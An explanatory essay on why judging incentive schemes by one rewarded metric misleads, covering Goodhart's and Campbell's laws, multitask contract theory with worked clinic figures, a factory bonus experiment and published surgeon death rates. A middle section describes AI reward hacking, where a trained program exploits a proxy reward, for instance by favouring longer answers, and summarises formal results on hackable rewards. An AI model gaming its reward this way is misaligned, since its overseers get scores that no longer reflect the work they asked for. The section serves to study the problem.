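# Why judging an incentive policy by one metric misleads, and what tracking several outcomes changes

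## What it means to judge an incentive by one metric

An incentive policy ties a consequence to a number. The consequence can be a bonus, a penalty, a place in a public ranking or, for an AI system, the reward used in training. Hospitals, schools, police forces and AI laboratories all run such policies. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each found reasons to distrust the easiest way of judging whether one worked, which is to check whether the number improved.

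In an invented example, a health authority wants sick people to get good care promptly. It cannot measure that in full, so it measures how long patients wait on average to see a doctor, and pays a clinic a bonus when the average stays under 30 minutes. Of the 100 patients who come on a normal day, 80 have simple complaints and wait 20 minutes each. The other 20 have complicated complaints, need a long appointment with a senior doctor, and wait 95 minutes each. The average wait is therefore 35 minutes. Some months into the scheme, the average has fallen to 20 minutes, and the authority announces a success.

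The authority may be right. Perhaps the clinic hired another senior doctor. But the doctors may instead be cutting every consultation short. The receptionist may be sending the twenty complicated patients to a hospital across town, which lowers the average from 35 minutes to 20 even though the remaining eighty wait as long as before. Or the staff may be registering each patient 15 minutes after they walk in, which also gives an average of 20.

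Good, prompt care is the *goal* here. The average wait is the *rewarded metric*, the number that determines the bonus. Like most rewarded metrics, it is also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that can't be fully measured. Consultation length, referrals to the hospital and the health of the complicated patients are *channels*, which are outcomes, groups of cases or behaviours that the bonus can change and that someone can observe separately. A *distortion* is a change in behaviour, intended or not, that improves the rewarded metric without serving the goal equally. *Gaming* is deliberate distortion, such as starting the clock late to win the bonus. A receptionist who sends complicated patients to the hospital in the sincere belief that it suits them better may distort the metric without gaming it.

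The authority can make two mistakes that are easily confused. It can reward a poor metric, and it can judge whether the reward worked by looking only at the rewarded metric. The second mistake is *single-metric evaluation*, and it is a mistake even when the metric was a sensible choice. Suppose waiting time was the best metric to reward, and the clinic really did hire a doctor. The authority still couldn't infer the hire from the fall in waiting time from 35 to 20, because the receptionist could have produced the same fall. Now suppose the metric was terrible, but the authority also counted referrals and telephoned a sample of patients. It would probably find the trouble and could drop the bonus. If it looked only at waiting times, it couldn't tell whether rewarding them was a mistake.

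### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known warning about rewarded metrics began as a joke about monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968 and was assigned to estimate the demand for money, which is how much money people and firms want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable for both a narrow definition of money (M1) and a broad one (£M3) that included interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this work as one argument for ending direct controls on bank credit. If the demand for money was predictable, the Bank could use interest rates instead.

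Then, in 1972 and 1973, bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The broad-money relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated, while M1 remained predictable. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart puts much of the blame on the new regime, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it straight back. He also notes that in most developed countries, the definition of money that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

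At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law: a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, is available in a 1984 reprint. He has never claimed much for the law. The memoir calls it a "jocular footnote", and *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of an account in his own voice, concedes that it rested on limited observation, in years when an oil shock and a property bust would have disturbed the figures anyway. The same account adds that authorities that have set a target want to show they met it, so they may hold back when they see someone manipulating the result, in order to claim a "success". The health authority in the clinic example may likewise prefer not to know what the receptionist is doing.

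Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar view from police records, job centres and schools. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed "pessimistic laws" that the more a society uses an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

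Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census and suspected the votes. Campbell thought this was because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently. In an employment office, changing the metric only changed the distortion. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, staff conducted quick and useless interviews. When managers rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest applicants, a shift in effort that economists later modelled formally.

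Campbell's best-remembered example is achievement tests, which he thought may well be valuable indicators when teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. Once the scores become the goal of teaching, he argued, they lose that value and also distort the teaching. An experiment in Texarkana paid private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, with fees that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test, and they defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. An outside evaluator uncovered the practice, though a second test with no money attached to it (an audit measure) might have exposed it too.

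The version most people now quote came later, in 1997, when the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her subject was audit in British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference entry for open scholarship, traces the line to a passage on examination performance. She observed that the more everyone expects an upper second-class degree, the less the grade distinguishes between students. She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, an accounting scholar who had used nearly the same words a year earlier. Her version is more sweeping than Goodhart's and Campbell's from the 1970s. Goodhart wrote "tend" and Campbell wrote of pressures that grow with use, whereas Strathern's sentence, taken literally, means that no rewarded metric carries any information.

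Whether Goodhart or Campbell came first depends on whether one counts publication or earlier versions. Goodhart gave his paper in 1975. Campbell's appeared in December 1976, but he had presented a version in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and Jeffery Rodamar, in *There Ought to Be a Law!* (2018), traces formulations of Campbell's law back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, holds that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell before Goodhart. That seems the fairest reading, and their independence matters more than the order because the same problem appeared in both bank deposits and classrooms.

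### Four ways the link can break

Both laws predict a failure but give little detail about how it happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal $G$ but can observe only a proxy $M$, and acts on $M$, for instance by accepting only cases where $M$ is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relationship between $M$ and $G$ collapse.

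The simplest mechanism is *regressional*. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, then choosing high values of $M$ also means choosing lucky noise. Score clinics so that a higher number means a shorter wait: the top clinic probably does give better care than average, and it probably also had a quiet month. When $G$ and the noise are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, the best guess at the goal is

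$$E[G \mid M=m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}\,(m-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $G$ and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of goal and noise. If care and luck contribute equally to the spread, a clinic 10 points above average is, on expectation, only 5 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), whose example is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, treats it as the easiest kind to beat, since an evaluator who knows the variances can apply the correction above.

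That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ turns negative among the top values of $M$. For example, if a few clinics had broken clocks that recorded absurdly short waits, those clinics would take most of the places at the very top of the league table.

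In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the metric beyond the range where anyone had checked that it tracks the goal. Cutting the clinic's wait from 60 minutes to 30 may go with better care, but a two-minute wait may mean that each consultation lasts only three minutes. The evaluator may have fitted too simple a relationship to the ordinary cases, or the relationship may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

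The *causal* form comes from the regulator's own intervention. Short waits and good care might go together because clinics with enough doctors have both. If the authority orders every clinic to see patients by appointment only, waits in the building shrink but the number of doctors stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the regulator is well informed. Someone with a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds can use it to build many windmills, which then slow the wind.

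The *adversarial* form needs a second party with its own aims, such as clinic staff who start the clock late to get the bonus. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category, along with the "cobra effect". That name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four types, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair as history, since Goodhart's money equation did not fail because of ordinary noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussions. For judging incentives, though, the regressional case is worth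 keeping, because it can mislead an evaluator even when nobody has changed their behaviour. A fall in average waits looks the same under all four mechanisms, so the authority has to look at something else to tell them apart.

### When the measure replaces the goal

Managers sometimes lose sight of what a metric was meant to measure. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term *surrogation* for managers coming to act as if the measure were the thing it stands for. A clinic manager might see that waits have fallen and sincerely tell the board that care has improved. Choi, Hecht and Tayler propose that this happens through attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question (is care better?) answer an easier one (are waits shorter?) without noticing the switch.

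Incentive pay made surrogation worse in their research, but greed cannot be the whole explanation, since managers kept surrogating after the incentive was removed and even when it cost them money. The incentive had a weaker effect when managers were paid on several measures of the same strategy instead of one. Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams, in *Surrogation Fundamentals* (2021), found that giving managers a measure can cause surrogation even when no pay is tied to it. Jeremiah Bentley's *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (2019) suggests that pay can lead people to bend their decisions towards the measure first and then come to believe in it, perhaps to make sense of what they have done.

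In a field study of 27 managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton found that some executives deliberately designed dashboards to produce surrogation, and that operational managers thought performance improved as a result. Their impression is poor evidence that surrogation helps, because managers who treat a metric as the goal itself are likely to see a better score as better performance.

### Rewards in machine learning

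In reinforcement learning, the incentive applies to a computer program. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule returns a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The program's rule for choosing what to do in each situation is called its *policy*, a different sense of the word from the health authority's policy. When no simple formula can score the result, as in answering questions, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. The reward model's score then serves as the reward for training the first program.

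A reward model is a proxy, and it can fail the way the clinic's metric fails. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which being informative tends to make answers both good and long. The reward model may then learn to favour length, and training against it yields longer answers that are no better. *Reward hacking* is the general term for an AI system scoring well by means that do not serve the goal behind the score. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trace it to a gap between the true reward and the proxy reward. They see the same gap after training, when a user's instructions leave something out and the easiest plan that satisfies them literally is one the user would have rejected. This can happen without any intent on the program's part, because training strengthens whatever raises the score.

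### Looking at more than one outcome

*Multi-channel tracking* means judging a policy by its rewarded metric together with channels that it does not reward. The phrase is descriptive, not an established term. Hospital quality-improvement teams use balancing measures, and clinical trialists use secondary outcomes. Software companies use guardrail metrics, which need not improve but must not worsen by more than a stated margin. In machine learning, the nearest equivalent is often a held-out test, which is not used to train the system. The clinic would record its average wait along with how long consultations last, how many patients the receptionist sends away, what happens to those patients, and when people actually arrive.

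Campbell assumed that using several indicators, all admittedly imperfect, would ease the problem, but he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had written on performance measures in 1956, doubted this. Manheim and Garrabrant partly agree with Ridgway. They work with a single metric for simplicity and remark that using several follows similar dynamics, but their remark concerns metrics that someone optimises. If the authority paid the clinic for long consultations as well as short waits, the staff would have two numbers to optimise. If it only monitored consultation length, without paying for it, they would have less reason to optimise it, at least until they learned that the bonus depends on what the authority sees.

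## Why the rewarded metric gives a biased answer

Noise in a metric can mislead an evaluator about one clinic in one month, but it averages out over enough clinics and months. Rewarding the metric causes an error that does not average out, because the reward changes what people do, and that change can affect the metric and the goal differently. Statisticians call this kind of error a bias. Collecting more of the same data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Economists worked out the logic around 1990 while trying to explain why so few employers pay by results.

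### Paying for one task out of several

In economists' usual model, a *principal* (such as an employer or a health authority) hires an *agent* whose effort it can't observe directly. Pay that depends on measured results makes the agent work harder, but it also exposes the agent to bad luck, so the principal has to pay extra to cover the risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, thought this trade-off alone left too much unexplained, such as why employers often pay fixed wages even where objective measures exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

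Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that most jobs contain several tasks. Paying for one task affects both how hard an agent works and how the agent divides attention among all the tasks. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality. If inspectors guarantee the quality, the workers may wear out the machines instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom saw the same issue in the American dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, as they would if teaching were a single task. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so they could drill the basic skills on the test.

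Commercial construction contracts commonly reward timely completion, while home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays are frequent and can be miserable for the household. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy or attention to detail. In their model of this case, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

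That result depends on strong assumptions. The builder does a certain amount of work without any bonus and doesn't care how it is divided between the tasks, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. Effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other, so even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes the builder put all their effort into it. A job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. With less extreme assumptions, a bonus for the measured task can be worth paying.

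### A small version with numbers

Suppose the authority scores the clinic so that a higher number means shorter waits. The staff can put effort $q$ into seeing patients sooner, effort $s$ into examining them carefully, and effort $m$ into padding the metric by starting the clock late. The authority observes only the metric $M$, but it cares about the goal $V$:

$$M = q + m, \qquad V = q + ws.$$

Here $w$ is the value of a unit of careful examination compared with a unit of promptness. The staff choose their three efforts to maximise

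$$i(q+s) + bM - \tfrac{1}{2}(q^2+s^2+m^2) - cqs.$$

The number $i$ is their own motivation, the satisfaction they get from a unit of either kind of real work. The bonus rate is $b$. The squared terms mean that each kind of effort becomes more tiring the more of it they do. The last term describes how far the two real tasks compete. If $c$ is positive, work on promptness makes careful examination more of a burden, and if $c$ is negative, each task makes the other easier. ($c$ has to lie between −1 and 1 for the problem to have a sensible solution.)

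The staff increase each effort until another unit would cost them as much as it brings in. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives

$$i+b-q-cs=0, \qquad i-s-cq=0, \qquad b-m=0.$$

The second equation says that $s = i - cq$. Putting this into the first gives $q(1-c^2) = i(1-c)+b$, and therefore

$$q = \frac{i}{1+c} + \frac{b}{1-c^2}, \qquad s = \frac{i}{1+c} - \frac{cb}{1-c^2}, \qquad m = b.$$

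With no bonus, the staff do equal amounts of the two real tasks and don't tamper with the clock. A bonus raises both promptness, $q$, and tampering, $m$. If the tasks compete, it also lowers careful work, $s$, even though the reward for careful work hasn't fallen. The staff put more effort into promptness, which makes careful work harder for them.

When $i = 3$ and $c = 0.5$, raising $b$ from 0 to 0.6 increases promptness from 2 to 2.8, reduces careful examination from 2 to 1.6, and increases padding from 0 to 0.6. The metric rises 70%, from 2 to 3.4. If careful examination is worth the same as promptness ($w = 1$), the bonus raises the goal by only 10%, from 4 to 4.4. If careful examination is worth three times as much ($w = 3$), the bonus lowers the goal from 8 to 7.6.

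In general, each unit of bonus changes the goal by $(1-wc)/(1-c^2)$, so the reward harms the goal exactly when $wc > 1$. Unmeasured work has to be important enough, and compete strongly enough, for the product to exceed one. With $c = 0.5$, the dividing line is $w = 2$, where the goal stays at 6 whatever the bonus. The same condition appears in Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula for rewarding one measured task beside an unmeasurable one: the best reward rate turns negative when $wc > 1$. Taken literally, the authority should fine the clinic for being prompt. Since staff could easily make patients wait longer to avoid the fine, the practical advice is to pay a fixed wage. (The authority must still decide what $w$ is, and asking how large it would have to be to reverse the verdict is one of the methods for reaching a decision from several outcomes.)

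In a second clinic, the tasks help each other, perhaps because patients whom a doctor examines properly the first time don't come back and lengthen the queue. Here $c = -0.5$ and $i = 1$. Without a bonus, this clinic looks exactly like the first, with 2 units of each real task. With a bonus of 0.6, careful examination rises to 2.4.

| | Promptness $q$ | Careful examination $s$ | Padding $m$ | Metric $M$ | Goal $V$ if $w=1$ | Goal $V$ if $w=3$ |
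|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either clinic, no bonus | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Tasks compete, bonus of 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Tasks help each other, bonus of 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 10 |

The two clinics have identical records on the metric. If $w = 3$, the bonus made care worse at one of them, while at the other it improved care by 2 units, more than the 1.4 that the metric shows. So a single-metric evaluation can be too harsh as well as too kind. The difference between the change in the metric and the change in the goal is

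$$\Delta M - \Delta V = b + \frac{wcb}{1-c^2}.$$

The first term is padding. The second is the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaced, and it is negative when the tasks help each other. Neither term comes from random variation, so a larger sample doesn't shrink them. A comparison group of clinics without a bonus would rule out other reasons for shorter waits, such as a mild winter, but both terms would remain, so the authority has to observe $s$ and $m$ separately.

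### Whether the metric and the goal respond alike

The economist George Baker studied a related problem, in which the agent knows better than the principal which actions are useful at a given moment. In his model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, an imperfect metric leads the agent to make an effort in the wrong circumstances, so the best reward is weaker than simpler theory suggests. They add that choosing different actions in different circumstances is mathematically the same as dividing effort among several tasks.

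A two-task version appears in Nuno-Ledesma (2020), in *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts*, a conference paper that its author marks as preliminary. For each activity, write down how much a unit of effort raises the metric and how much it raises the goal. The first list of numbers forms an arrow $\gamma$ and the second an arrow $\delta$. If the activities don't compete and nobody minds risk, the best reward rate is

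$$b^* = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert\gamma\rVert}\cos\theta,$$

where the bars denote an arrow's length and $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows. The ratio of lengths only corrects for units. The cosine equals 1 when metric and goal respond to every activity in the same proportions, and it falls to 0 when the arrows are at right angles, in which case the metric is useless as a basis for pay.

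In the clinic with $c = 0$, the bonus does not affect careful examination, so only promptness and padding matter. Both raise the metric by 1, but only promptness raises the goal, so the metric's arrow is (1, 1) and the goal's is (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and the formula gives a best bonus of ½. If nobody could tamper with the clock, the best bonus would be 1.

Baker's result therefore means that a metric can correlate with the goal and still be a bad one to reward. The angle depends on what happens to waits and to care when staff try to raise the score, not on whether short waits went with good care in past records.

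Nuno-Ledesma tested the formula in a laboratory, with an angle of 17 degrees for one group of subjects and 71 for the other. In the second group, one activity contributed about seven times as much to quality as the other, but the metric gave the less useful activity five times as much weight as the more useful one. Subjects in both groups favoured what the metric rewarded, at the expense of quality. The theory predicted the direction of the effects better than their size. When the angle was small and the reward was weaker than the formula recommends, profit fell less than predicted, because subjects worked harder than their pay justified. The same may happen in a real workplace, which is a reason not to treat the formula as a precise recommendation.

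### The same problem in a program's reward

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions that leave things out to contracts that can't specify everything. It urges AI researchers to treat a badly specified reward as a fundamental problem, not merely as poor engineering. Two mathematical results make the comparison more exact.

The first concerns whether a proxy is ever safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if the two disagree about the order of at least one pair of policies that a program could follow. In symbols, there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

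$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the total reward that a policy can expect. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the owner rewards it only for the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is the wrong way round. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, no such reversal exists. The proxy overlooks the kitchen but never prefers a worse outcome.

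That safety disappears if the robot can also clean the bedroom nine days in ten and the kitchen every day. This policy scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.9 to the owner, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. The proxy now ranks the attic higher and the owner ranks it lower, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a program can mix its actions in any proportions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the program takes each action in each situation. When those frequencies can shift a little in every direction, some shift will raise one reward and lower the other unless the pair meets one of those two conditions. If the program can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

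The theorem establishes only that a bad pair exists, and training may never come across it. The definition also counts harmless reversals. A dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change would earn little reward for doing so, but nobody should worry that training will lead to that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five settings out of nine. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also object, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, that you can't tell from hackability whether the resulting behaviour is beneficial or harmful. In the first clinic with $w = 1$, for example, the metric is hackable because staff could pad the clock and slack off a little, but what they actually do under the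 bonus raises the goal from 4 to 4.4.

The second result describes what happens if optimisation never stops. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. In its example, the designers of a website that ranks content value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two in the proxy, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the example caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100.

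Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, the other two attributes start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The total value is then 16. As the site shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5. After that, the gains in revenue and engagement are smaller than the losses in the other two. The process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The proxy, revenue plus engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1. An evaluator who measured all four attributes when the total was 20 would have been right to approve of the site.

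The damage in that example is limited, but under the theorem's assumptions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. All attributes must draw on a shared limit, so that one can't rise for ever unless another falls. Moving the world too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad (formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set). Diminishing returns to each attribute are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, which the floor at zero prevented in the example. The robot must also keep optimising to the end, whereas the clinic's staff stop much earlier, because extra effort tires them and they take some satisfaction in careful work. The theorem is therefore a warning about strong and prolonged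 optimisation, and it doesn't predict the effect of a modest bonus.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes would prevent the harm. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. Alternatively, the person can periodically inspect the world and rewrite the proxy around whatever matters most at that point, which works if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly relative to the inspections. Without such limits, the person can guarantee against a loss only by switching the robot off immediately. Both remedies require tracking attributes outside the proxy, so they are more like tracking several outcomes than searching for a perfect metric.

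Adding something to a reward can also misspecify it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that keeps the full, large reward for the real goal and adds a small one for a step on the way there. After reaching the goal, an agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little reward, so staying at the intermediate step can yield a higher average reward. When it does, an agent that maximises the proxy never moves on. Like the two theorems, this analysis doesn't establish how often the problem occurs in real training, and the measurements on language models discussed later give a better idea of that.

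### A test in Chinese factories

Testing the multitask model on people requires a measure of $s$ that the workers don't know about, since they may protect their quality if they think someone is checking. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) took such a measure at five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers did simple individual jobs such as packing alarm devices or fitting parts into clock modules. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the output and did not record who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check all the output and trace each defect to a worker.

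After some hours of normal work, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped, so each worker could be compared with and without the bonus offer. In one session, the bonus added about 40% to a day's pay.

The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4% compared with the encouraging letter. Encouragement alone had raised output by about 9% over normal work, so anyone comparing output under the bonus only with normal work would have put the bonus's effect at more than 25%.

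The averages combine two very different results. In the three factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and defects by 97.0%. In the other two, which already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant increase in defects. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) report the same difference in the journal version, which has the same title. They explain that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit, so a further incentive could do little more. The small clinic model can't reproduce this, because in it each extra unit of bonus has the same effect as the last. To do so, Hong and colleagues have to assume that extra effort gets harder at an increasing rate. The researchers didn't assign the usual pay system at random, so something else about the two piece-rate factories could explain the difference, although the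 managers told them that the workers were much alike.

For the flat-wage workers, the experiment is good evidence that $c$ is positive. It doesn't establish that the bonus harmed the factories, which also depends on $w$. Suppose 1% of units were faulty before the bonus. For every 100 units workers made before, they would now make about 116, including 2 faulty ones. The factory would gain 15 good units and 1 bad one, so the bonus would harm it only if a faulty clock did more than 15 times as much harm as a good clock did good. If 10% had been faulty, the factory would gain 6 good units and 10 bad ones, and the bonus would look doubtful. We therefore can't tell from a 72% increase in the defect rate whether the bonus harmed the factories unless we also know the starting rate and how much harm a defect does.

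The conditions also made the theory's prediction more likely to hold than it would be under most permanent schemes. Each session lasted about three days, the workers thought the bonus was a one-off, and they had no reason to think anyone would trace bad work to them.

### Schemes that show no loss

Many incentive schemes show no such trade-off. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as mixed and the effects as small. Several field experiments that paid for quantity found no fall in quality, as did the experiments that paid teachers in Kenya and India, discussed below. These results need explaining if rewarded work displaces unrewarded work.

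Part of the explanation is that people often know someone is watching their unrewarded work. Two members of the same research team had earlier run a bonus experiment in one of these factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no trade-off. An experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor is more telling because both results appeared in the same people. They paid referees for an economics journal to submit their reports on time. Reports arrived faster, and the quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, didn't suffer. Their reports to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

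Some employers have also fixed the scheme before anyone evaluates it. *Multitasking at work*, a review by the economist Ann Bartel for IZA World of Labor, describes Safelite, an American company that began paying its installers for each windscreen they fitted. Productivity rose by over 40% in a year, but the quality of the work fell. Safelite then required installers to repair their own faulty work before taking new jobs. Someone who studied only the amended scheme would see high output and decent quality, and might conclude that paying per windscreen had never put quality at risk.

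However, measuring an outcome isn't always enough to keep it from getting worse. In 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare began publishing some of the quality measures its inspectors collected at nursing homes. According to the same review, one study found that the published measures improved while the unpublished ones deteriorated significantly, even though inspectors kept recording both. The homes evidently cared more about what prospective customers could see. The study couldn't determine whether residents were worse off overall.

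A stronger form of the objection is that the theory can explain any result. One can attribute a decline in unrewarded work to competition between tasks, an improvement to tasks helping each other, and no change to monitoring. This is a fair criticism of explanations made after the fact, but it applies less to the factory experiment, where the researchers chose tasks with unobserved quality to create the conditions under which the theory predicts a loss. The theory's prediction for competing tasks also held when Quebec weakened an incentive by moving some of its physicians from payment per service to a daily fee plus a smaller payment per service. They provided fewer billable services and spent more time on each.

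An evaluator therefore can't assume the sign of $c$ and has to measure the unrewarded work, even when the theory seems to make the answer obvious. The case of the journal's referees suggests that people may protect work they know someone can see, so an evaluation that openly tracks quality may find no loss partly because people know quality is being tracked. That finding would not show that the same bonus is safe once the tracking stops.

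## Death rates of heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania

Surgeons can often choose their patients, much as the employment-office staff in Campbell's example chose easy applicants. The factory workers in Fujian could raise their output by taking less care, but they couldn't choose easier work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of hospitals and surgeons that performed coronary bypass surgery, an operation that uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked artery of the heart. The states paid no bonus, but a surgeon with a high death rate could lose reputation and patients.

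### What the states published

New York's health commissioner had noticed that deaths and complications varied widely between hospitals. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, the state first released results to the *New York Times* in 1990, with hospitals identified only by number. The names came out the next day, and figures for individual surgeons followed after a lawsuit under freedom-of-information law. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons from November 1992. *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (Cost Management for Cardiac Care, 1997) describes New York's annual report, which by the middle of the decade covered 31 hospitals and every surgeon who had performed more than 200 bypasses in three years.

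Raw death rates would have been unfair to surgeons who took very ill patients, so the states used risk adjustment. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from age, other illnesses and the state of the heart, as the hospital recorded them. Adding up these chances gives the number of deaths to expect among a surgeon's patients, and then

$$\text{risk-adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}} \times \text{state average}.$$

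Suppose 6 of a surgeon's 200 patients die in a state where the average death rate is 3%. Her adjusted rate is 2.25% if the model predicted 8 deaths, and 4.5% if it predicted 4.

The early results looked excellent. Edward Hannan and colleagues followed all 57,187 patients who had a bypass and no other heart surgery in New York between 1989 and 1992. The risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, count this study among the most influential on the subject and note that death rates fell among providers who had started with good, middling and poor results.

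### The patients a surgeon declines

The published rate covers only people who had the operation, so a patient whom a surgeon declines counts in neither the observed nor the expected deaths, whatever happens next. Risk adjustment removes the temptation to decline patients only if the model uses as much information about the patient as the surgeon has.

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Ninety have a 2% chance of dying from the operation, and the model estimates this correctly. The model gives the other ten a 10% chance, but the surgeon has examined them and can tell that it is really 20%. If she operates on everyone, 3.8 patients die on average while the model predicts 2.8, so her adjusted rate is 36% worse than the state average. If she declines the ten, actual and predicted deaths are both 1.8, and her adjusted rate improves by 26% to match the state average, with no change in her skill.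 But if those ten patients have a 40% chance of dying over the same period without surgery, four of them die on average instead of two, and deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.8 to 5.8.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that a surgeon may have reason to decline ill patients even when the model is right on average. A surgeon with 200 operations and a death rate of 2.5% has five deaths, and two more through bad luck would raise the rate to 3.5%. Results vary more among very ill patients, so a surgeon who fears a bad ranking more than she values a good one will want fewer of them. If skill matters most in difficult operations, a weak surgeon also has a motive to stick to healthier patients, because her results will then be hard to distinguish from a good surgeon's.

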